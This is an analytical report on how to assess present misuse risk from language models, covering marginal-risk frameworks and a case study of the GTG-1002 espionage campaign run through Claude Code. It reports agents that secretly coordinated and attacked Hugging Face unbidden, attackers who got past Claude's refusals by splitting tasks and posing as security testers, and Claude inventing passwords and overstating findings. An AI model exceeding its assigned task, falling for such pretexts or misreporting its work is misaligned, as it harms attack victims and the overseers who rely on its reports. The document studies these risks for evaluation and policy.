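# Assessing present misuse risk from large language models: measured and alarmist views

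## What present misuse risk is, and how it differs from AGI risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause harm on purpose, for instance to break into a company's network or to get help with a weapon. Analysts disagree sharply about how large it is today. Coker (2026) reports in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* that Selena Larson, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026 that the idea of AI automatically making criminals better hackers was "marketing nonsense". Two months earlier, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI systems might be able to take over the entire internet.

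These statements don't contradict each other, because they have different subjects. Larson was describing what criminals do with AI now, while Amodei was describing what AI systems might do next year without any criminal telling them to. Both could be right, or both wrong, and we can learn very little about runaway swarms from evidence about phishing emails. People often switch from one subject to the other when they argue publicly about AI danger.

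### The technology, as far as the argument needs it

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, including computer code. Developers train it by feeding it examples and adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. ChatGPT and Claude are services that run such models on machines their developers control.

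A language model by itself only returns text. An agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run a command and use the result to choose its next step. This matters for misuse because a chatbot can explain an attack to a person, who still has to carry it out, whereas an agent can carry out some of the steps itself.

Safeguards are measures developers take against misuse, such as training models to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Such an announcement shows that the company caught some attempts, but not how many it missed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,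 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, looked at safeguards more generally. It found that getting harmful answers out of models had become harder, but that users could still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

Open-weight models pose a separate problem because anyone can download one, run it and modify it without the developer's supervision. The developer cannot recall it, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Misuse is also harder to measure, because a company can count the misuse it detects on its own service but cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

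### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Intent distinguishes misuse from other AI risks. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security firm Sophos, describes an especially clear case. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker inside a customer's network using around a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against commercial security products. The agents produced nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 techniques for evading detection, and the same attacker later used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos added that the methods were not new, so it remains unclear how much the agents contributed, even though they were clearly involved.

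An accident is unintended harm caused by a system failure. For example, a model may make up a fact, write faulty code, or give bad medical advice that harms a patient who follows it. Bengio and colleagues call these failures malfunctions.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues also class this as a malfunction, but this report treats it separately because the fear of a future catastrophe rests mainly on it. No full example exists. The nearest partial one occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult hacking test. Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, reported that some 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that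 hosts AI models. Nobody had assigned them that target. The episode falls short of the definition because it ended and investigators could reconstruct parts of it afterwards.

Misuse and loss of control overlap a little. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could deliberately design or instruct a system to escape human control, which would be both. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also more useful to a criminal and harder to contain if it goes wrong, so the same hacking test can be relevant to both risks.

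Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means future AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. From here on, AGI risk means the risk of catastrophe from such AI, mainly through loss of control.

### Two questions, and two arguments for separating them

The dispute is about how much harm people do with AI models now, beyond what they would have done anyway, and how likely a catastrophe from AGI is. Investigators can study present harm with incident records, loss figures and controlled trials, but a catastrophe from AGI has not happened. Bengio and colleagues write that some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while the case for others relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

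The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early and influential case for separating the two risks. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 was released, he complained that much of the literature equated the risk of AI with the risk of superintelligence. He did not think language models had much to do with AGI, but he still worried about what he called "Mediocre AI", systems that are unreliable but widely deployed.

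Marcus argued that people of ordinary intelligence have caused plenty of disasters, and that the critical variable was usually their access to power. One fool with the nuclear codes, for example, could destroy the world. By 2023, criminals had heard of language models, and companies were connecting the models to outside software and, through it, to other people. Marcus cited a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that the models could help criminals commit online fraud faster, more convincingly and at greater scale.

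Marcus makes a good case that AI can be dangerous without being highly intelligent, but a weaker one about how dangerous it is. He suggested that terrorism aided by language models could perhaps lead to nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic, then acknowledged that nobody had any idea how likely this was. An incident in the summer of 2026 also complicates his contrast between intelligence and access. He was thinking mostly of access that people give to a machine, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which means that a sufficiently skilled system can gain access nobody granted.

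A later article, Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, makes the same point from an AI safety perspective. It argues that talk of AGI makes danger easy to dismiss. People disagree about what AGI is, and the bar is high enough to seem remote, so many readers treat every catastrophic risk as a distant hypothetical. But an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs only a model that is very good at biology. Models have so far improved unevenly and are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If that continues, the article argues, the first society-wide risks should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere.

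This argument concerns what could happen, not how much misuse is happening. Its biological example also assumes that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, but Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say how much material barriers still hold back would-be attackers. The article also seems to concede too much when it grants that loss of control depends on AGI. A lesser loss of control seems possible well below the AGI threshold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not AGI by the usual definitions, yet they did serious things that their developer had not asked for and did not know about.

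### Who answers what

Two questions with a high and a low answer each give four combinations, although real people fit them loosely.

Amodei currently rates both risks as high. In a video address to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, he named the two main risks as misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and developers losing control of their models. He said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

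In 2023, Marcus held that misuse was a serious risk and that AGI was not close, but he would have objected to others using his view against people who worry about AGI. He wrote that it was "not an either/or situation" and that handling the models of the time was practice for handling later ones, which might be harder to control. When a critic wanted AI ranked against the world's other dangers, he replied that doctors should work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

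The reverse view, that models pose little danger now but will pose a great deal later, is hard to find in pure form in 2026. Amodei comes closest in his account of the recent past. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Marcus thought the same models already posed enormous risks, but he was considering what a fraudster could do with them, while Amodei was considering what a model could do by itself and whether studying it would teach researchers how to control its successors.

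The remaining group rates both risks as low. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the closest well-known example, though they do not dismiss misuse. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they treat AI as a technology that will spread gradually and that ordinary defences can largely manage.

Larson's reported remarks concern criminals and their tools, and do not address AGI. A person's view of one risk does not imply a view of the other, though commentators are often tempted to infer one. A researcher who finds clumsy malware is not necessarily a sceptic about superintelligence, and somebody who fears superintelligence does not necessarily think that current AI gives every hacker expert help.

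### What "measured" and "alarmist" mean

A measured assessment makes claims as strong as its evidence supports and states its uncertainty and what it compares the risk with. An alarmist assessment claims more danger than its evidence supports. These terms describe how well the evidence supports a claim, not its tone, and either kind of claim may turn out to be true or false.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Agents reliably failed at longer tasks, and attempts to evade oversight had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratory settings, where the models usually failed or got caught. They also reported that the length of task an agent could handle had been doubling about every seven months, and they drew only on evidence published before December 2025. Their claim was measured, but within months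 OpenAI's agents had coordinated in secret and attacked a real company. The claim may still be strictly true, since people did regain control, but it no longer justifies the comfort many readers would have taken from it. Anyone who repeats it in December 2026 without its date makes the opposite error to alarmism, by claiming more safety than the evidence supports.

Amodei's forecast is on the frightening side. He worries that a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He bases this on one incident, which by his own account did minimal economic damage, and on a judgement about how fast capabilities are growing. Whether the forecast is alarmist depends on how good that judgement is, not on the size of the imagined disaster. His window runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to check the forecast.

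People who warn about AI also accuse one another of alarmism. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised people who called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. People at the same company can also differ in how they describe the risk. Five days after Larson's talk, Moore (2026), in *Every organization has to invest in getting this right*, reported that Proofpoint's own chief executive was warning of a whole new generation of cyber threats. In a Proofpoint survey from July, 65% of organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack said AI had made it more effective (Infosecurity Magazine, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). That figure reflects what victims believed, though they seldom see how the attacker worked.

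### What depends on the answer

Developers have to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although their tests had not shown this. Such caution can be reasonable when the possible harm is very large, but tighter filters block some legitimate biologists and security researchers as well as criminals.

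If Larson is right that defence stays fundamentally the same, companies should spend their security budgets on the known weaknesses they have neglected for years. But more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter in August 2026 warning of a "limited window" to prepare for far more widespread and sophisticated attacks. Companies may need to do much of the same work under either view, but how fast they should do it and how much they should spend would be very different.

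Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the balance had shifted toward acting. Until then, safety advocates had mostly asked for modest steps, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, but he now considered the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable". The rules a government should write, and when it should write them, also depend on which risk it has in mind. Banning a criminal's account can stop that criminal, but it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were working for their own developer.

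## Stating a misuse claim so that it can be tested

The claim that AI helps criminals is too vague to test. For example, most of the ransomware victims in Proofpoint's survey said AI had made the attack more effective, but this could mean more effective than an attack by the same gang without AI, an attack by a different gang, or a typical attack two years earlier. Each comparison could give a different answer.

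A testable claim specifies the attackers, the task they use the model for, the model and its safeguards, the defences they face, the harm that counts, and the baseline of what would happen without the model. For example, one could claim that gangs with no fluent English speakers take more money from small British firms by using a commercial chatbot to write fake invoices than they would with templates and translation software. The claim would assume that the chatbot's refusals are in place and that the firms have the email filters they use today. It may be false, but a researcher would know what to measure to test it.

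Changing any part of the claim can change whether it is true. A spy agency with its own linguists would probably gain much less from the same chatbot. A gang that has removed the refusals from an open-weight model could use it to write things the chatbot won't. If harm is measured by the number of fake invoices firms receive rather than the money they lose, the claim could be true even if no firm has lost any.

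### The marginal risk framework

The usual starting point for this kind of analysis is a paper about open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much misuse risk such models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They called this addition the marginal risk. The 25 authors included Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author on "AI as Normal Technology", and several people at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their framework has six steps:

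1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and would probably use different methods.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which can be technical, like spam filters, or legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
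5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, either with new defences or by improving old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Step 4 takes much of the work, and it depends on steps 2 and 3. If a model repeats biological facts that are already on Wikipedia, it duplicates an existing risk. A phishing email written by a model still has to get past filters that work on both human and machine writing.

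Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software security flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but once a user had adapted an open image model to depict a specific person, somebody with no skill could make them. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, and there were already documented victims.

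The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024. It rested on two assumptions: that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The second assumption looks much less safe now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in 2026. Because it was written down, as step 6 requires, a later reader can at least see which premise to recheck.

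They also scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four of the six contained no evidence of marginal risk. A study of personalised phishing did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections built into email services and operating systems. One on disinformation showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably much larger. A study of pandemic pathogens made no comparison with what people could find online. The one complete study concerned computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. It measured the starting level (under 1% of the material on the forums it covered was photorealistic and computer-generated) and traced most of the computer-generated material to one open family of image models.

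Seven studies are a small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues both picked and graded them. They said that an incomplete analysis could not show an increased risk by itself, but was not necessarily flawed. It can't show that the risk is small either, though people sometimes cite the paper as if it did.

The idea has since become standard. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, repeated the six steps within months. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, treats heightened marginal risk as one reason for a company's safety framework to cover a danger, meaning that the model must be more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, still criticizes most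 evaluations for not systematically comparing models with such baselines.

### From "could" to "does"

Kapoor and colleagues list what a complete argument contains. A researcher also needs to know which methods can supply the evidence. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) sort these methods by the question they help answer about a system X and a malicious use Y. The framework is named after its three questions, which concern plausibility (can X do Y at all?), performance (how well does X do Y?) and observed use (do people actually use X for Y?).

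Researchers mostly test plausibility by red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get the harmful result out of the system. They can do this before the system is released and anyone is harmed. A success proves that the harmful result is possible, but a failure is hard to interpret, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might have brought out an ability that the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

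Performance has to be judged against a baseline. A model can be capable of a harmful task and still be useless to a criminal, because it is expensive, unreliable or no better than what the criminal already has. Researchers measure performance with standard tests, experiments and cost models. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, political scientists sent human-written and AI-written letters from supposed constituents to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often, so somebody could plausibly use a model to fake public opinion. By contrast, when students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens in 2023, nobody checked whether a search engine would have done as well. The exercise still drew attention from policymakers and the press. Later trials added that comparison to measure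 biological uplift, which is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from having the model.

Investigators who study observed use ask what people did with the system, who they were and how often they did it. Their evidence comes from companies' monitoring, journalism, open-source investigation and incident databases. This evidence can correct wrong guesses about who the attackers will be. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into their networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. The weakness of this evidence is that misuse is secret. If undetected cases differ from detected ones, the record is biased, and collecting more public cases may make the bias worse.

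The three stages help readers interpret news about AI misuse. A demonstration that a model can write malware is evidence only of plausibility, while a company's report of the accounts it has banned is evidence of observed use. Goldstein and Sastry wrote mainly about people using AI and said less about agents that act on their own, a gap that matters more in 2026 than it did in 2024.

### Putting numbers into the comparison

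Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying how often people start an attack, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. They do this once without AI and once with it, and the difference is the marginal risk. In its simplest form:

marginal harm = (attempts × success rate × loss per success) with the model − (attempts × success rate × loss per success) without it

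In an invented example, a fraudster who writes emails by hand sends 1,000, and 2% succeed. That makes 20 victims, who lose $5,000 each, or $100,000 in total. With a language model, the fraudster sends 4,000 emails in the same time. Email providers notice the increase and adapt their filters, so only 0.75% succeed. There are now 30 victims, who lose $150,000 in total, so the marginal harm is $50,000.

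The fraudster became four times as productive, but losses rose by only half. Most of the difference is due to the filters, as becomes clear when the success rate changes and everything else stays the same:

| Success rate with the model | Victims | Total loss | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (filters do not adapt) | 80 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.75% | 30 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.5% | 20 | $100,000 | $0 |
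| 0.4% | 16 | $80,000 | −$20,000 |

A drop from 0.75% to 0.5% removes all the marginal harm. So a study that shows only that a model writes phishing emails four times as fast does not establish whether the model does enormous damage or none. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends a similar exercise for real processes, which is to start with historical figures for every step, substitute AI figures at one step, then at all the steps where AI could take over, and see what changes.

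The example compares outcomes with and without the model, which is easily confused with comparing this year to last year. Suppose the filters would have improved anyway, so that emails written by hand would now succeed only 1.5% of the time. The baseline loss would then fall to $75,000, and the marginal harm would rise to $75,000. A before-and-after comparison would understate that harm by a third.

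Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The number of attempts is hard to predict from a model's abilities, because it also depends on whether criminals decide to use the model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that cost is a large part of that decision, because attackers who want money are likely to adopt a tool that makes an existing operation much cheaper. A model could therefore cause a lot of harm without giving attackers any new abilities.

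*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to estimate the terms of the formula for hacking. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected annual loss, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers or made attacks more likely to succeed, and in others it mainly raised the damage.

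These numbers should be treated with considerable caution. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses. For the full set of scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five invented experts. Where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times theirs. In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce risk, part of the reduction may have come from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty. The paper describes its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The work can still help people who disagree about whether AI makes ransomware worse find out whether they differ over the number of gangs,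 the success rate or the size of the ransom.

### The baseline that keeps rising

The most serious objection to marginal risk concerns the choice of baseline. "Without the model" could mean without any modern AI, or without this model but with all the others on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline their safety policies used.

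The choice can decide the result. Suppose two companies have each released a model that lets the fraudster above do the extra $50,000 of damage, and that using both adds no more than using one. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no damage, because without it the fraudster would use the other, even though the two models together add $50,000.

Small increases in harm can also add up across releases. If each new model raises losses by 10%, and each increase is considered acceptable on its own, losses of $100,000 grow to about $214,000 after eight releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" pattern and adds that companies share no common baseline, which makes their claims hard to compare.

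Some companies had written the moving baseline into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 13 company safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found at least six that referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

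The reasoning behind such clauses is that safeguards on one model do little good if a rival's model lacks them. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because two models can have complementary strengths. They add that the argument would sound odd in other industries, since it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

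The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a version of the same problem. It would check open models most intensively if they exceed the closed frontier and less intensively if they are well below it. But the frontier moves, and a model well below it in 2026 may be more capable than any model available in 2024.

An April 2026 LessWrong essay, *marginal risk is bs*, attacks the concept more harshly. It argues that marginal risk has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risk-taking, and that the numbers don't help developers much, since with only three to ten companies at the frontier, one company's share should be at least a tenth of the total. A reader disputed this with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. The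 arithmetic is right, but I think it helps the essay's main point more than it hurts it, since each developer's marginal contribution looks small because the risk from the others is so high.

The best reply is to measure risk against a fixed earlier baseline, such as the technology of 2023. In the invented cases above, this reveals the $50,000 that neither company would acknowledge and the doubling that eight acceptable steps produced. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. The nine hacking models already use a baseline with little or no AI.

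A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate every year, as fewer people work without AI and defences change. It can also be the wrong comparison for some decisions, because withdrawing one model in 2026 would not restore the conditions of 2023. A developer estimating the effect of one release needs the present-day baseline, while a government needs the fixed one to tell whether its citizens are in more danger than before. Williams and colleagues object to using competitors as the baseline, but they still think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk.

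### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues recommended that governments consider further policy interventions if the marginal risk proved significant once researchers had reduced the uncertainty. This puts the burden of proof on those who fear harm. Since most of the studies they reviewed were incomplete, the recommendation in practice favoured waiting in 2024.

In other industries, the maker often has to show that a product is safe. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues note, American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't satisfy that rule by pointing out that nobody has proved the aircraft dangerous. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* comes from MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI. The paper argues that AI companies' public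 plans fall below what mature fields expect of a risk assessment, even though the worst case in those fields is far less severe than human extinction.

The six steps do not settle this, so someone can accept Kapoor and colleagues' method and still reject their advice to policymakers. A regulator could require a developer to complete the steps and show that the marginal risk is low before release, or it could require critics to show that the risk is high. The precautionary principle would favour the first requirement when the possible harm is severe. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh the risks of openness against its benefits.

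### Disasters too rare to count

The formula works best for harms that happen often. Suppose, in another invented case, that a disaster costing $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that a new model doubles the chance to 2 in 1,000. The model adds $100 million a year in expected harm, far more than in the fraudster case. But the chance of a decade with no disaster is 99% without the model and 98% with it, so a decade with no disaster would be almost no evidence about whether the model had raised the risk.

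Murray, Barrett and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. If the chance of an attack had been 10% a year, for instance, there would have been only a 4% chance of going thirty years without one. The record rules out some claims about the baseline risk, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk while language models are new.

Where records are lacking, the researchers use structured expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does. They break the disaster into steps and ask experts to give, for each step, a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers then combine the ranges by having a computer sample from them many times. To test expert review of the baseline figures, the researchers gave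 one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the expert objected to all three.

One expert caught three planted errors, which is encouraging but hardly validates the method. In the ransomware study, another expert gave a figure for the effect of AI that was three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The method makes a guess explicit and open to criticism, which is better than leaving it vague, but the result is still largely a guess.

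None of these methods helps with a misuse that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues concede this about their framework, and Goldstein and Sastry about theirs. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI with a synthetic voice breaking into air traffic radio and causing a crash. If nobody asks whether this could happen, nobody will test whether the AI would fool the pilots.

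## Checking whether AI made a difference in a reported attack

Public arguments about misuse often start from a news story about a single attack. Such a story can be right about the damage and wrong about AI's part in it, so it helps to ask six questions in order:

1. Did the attack happen? Victims, police or a national security agency can usually confirm this.
2. Did the attackers use AI? Good evidence includes an AI company's own logs, or instructions to a model left inside the malware. Fluent emails and tidy code are weak evidence, because people write those too.
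3. What did the AI do? Correcting the grammar of a ransom note and breaking into a server both count as "using AI".
4. Would the attack have worked without it? This is the baseline question, asked of one case.
5. What did the victims lose?
6. Who is the source, what could that source see, and has anybody else confirmed it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the incident is not evidence about misuse of AI. Even if the answer to the second is yes, AI may not have made much difference to the attack. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes LAMEHUG, malware that a Russian hacking group built to contain prewritten instructions for a language model. The group clearly used AI, but the security firm CrowdStrike judged that this did not make LAMEHUG meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

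### The espionage campaign Anthropic reported

The most debated case is one Anthropic made public in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) states that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, used Anthropic's model Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it while banning the accounts.

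Anthropic is about as well placed as any observer can be to know whether the attackers used AI, because they worked through Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software, and their requests passed through its systems. It has weaker evidence on whether the break-ins succeeded, because part of that evidence was Claude's own progress reports, which sometimes included successes that had not happened. Anthropic said it had validated the handful of successful break-ins but did not explain how.

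The attackers had built a program that took a target from a human operator, divided the attack into small technical tasks and passed these to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

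Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but didn't say what it was counting. The person's share of that break-in would be only about 3 or 4% if the unit were time. The human share would be much larger if the estimate covered all the labour behind the campaign, because it leaves out the work of building the framework. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, called this the hardest part of the system and said it took intensive human work. He also said the operation was not fully automatic, since Claude had to wait for a person to review its results before it moved from mapping a target to testing its defences.

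It is also unclear how often people stepped in. Anthropic's shorter web summary gives perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign", but the company used "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the work against one target. If it meant the work against one target, and all 30 targets had gone through every stage, the operators would have made 120 to 180 such decisions.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time Claude saved them.

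#### Would it have worked without Claude?

Anthropic's own account suggests that a skilled team could have carried out the same campaign by hand. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely used security-testing tools. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. His written testimony, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator.

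Dividing the total work by the operator's share gives a similar figure. An operator who does 10% of the work gets as much done as ten people, and one who does 20% gets as much done as five. Both figures assume that Claude's work was as useful as a person's, which is doubtful because it invented passwords, and they leave out the time spent on the framework. Five to ten times is therefore better read as an upper range for the labour saved while the campaign was running.

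How much that saving helps depends on the attacker. A state agency could probably have found ten hackers, so Claude may have let it attack more targets at once, or freed its staff for other work, without giving it any new ability. A gang with one capable member would gain more. The campaign is poor evidence for Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups could now potentially mount attacks like this, because the hardest part needed skilled people and the attackers had considerable resources.

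#### What was lost, and who says so

Anthropic reported that the attackers had extracted a large amount of private data, created hidden accounts to keep their access, and probably passed that access on to other teams. It did not name any victims or estimate the financial damage. The financial damage from espionage is rarely obvious, but without knowing whose data the group took, outsiders cannot tell how serious the intelligence loss was.

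Security researchers complained most about the missing technical evidence. Security firms that describe an attack normally publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that others can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done.

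Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had signed agreements with it. Graham later told Congress the same thing and said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers the charge that Anthropic kept the evidence to itself, and it means some outsiders can check the story, but it doesn't show readers whether any of them did. The analyst Jeremy Kirk, quoted by Information Age, accepted that AI would let attackers work at greater scale, but wanted to hear from one of the 30 organisations. Such an account would be better evidence than anything Anthropic could publish about itself.

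Some of the criticism was weaker. Information Age also reported that Beaumont had tried to replicate the attack and found that it didn't work because of a bug. But Anthropic had not released the attackers' framework, so his failure to replicate the attack is weak evidence about the original. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator alarmed by the report that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to want confirmation, but they are not evidence about what happened in September.

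Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the attack. It cited the network the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and their work schedule, which matched Chinese office hours and holidays. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they may have wanted the publicity. If Anthropic is wrong about China, its logs could still accurately show what Claude did, but the answer to the baseline question would change because it depends on how many skilled people the attackers already had.

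#### Later confirmation

Several later publications treat the campaign as established, but they trace back to the same company, Anthropic. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that many defenders use, lists more than 20 techniques for the campaign. It cites a single source for each, and the details match Anthropic's report. CSIS calls the campaign "one of the first confirmed cases of its kind", but offers no confirmation besides Anthropic's disclosure.

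Anthropic returned to the case in June 2026 with *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared GTG-1002 with the other users in a set of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only about 30 catalogued techniques, as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru, Moix and Klein attributed the higher score to the way the framework chained the techniques together. They also wrote that the group had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets, a claim that was not in the November report. The score is Anthropic's own measure of how concerning a case is and draws on the same kind of internal evidence as before, so it helps explain the company's view of the campaign but does not confirm it.

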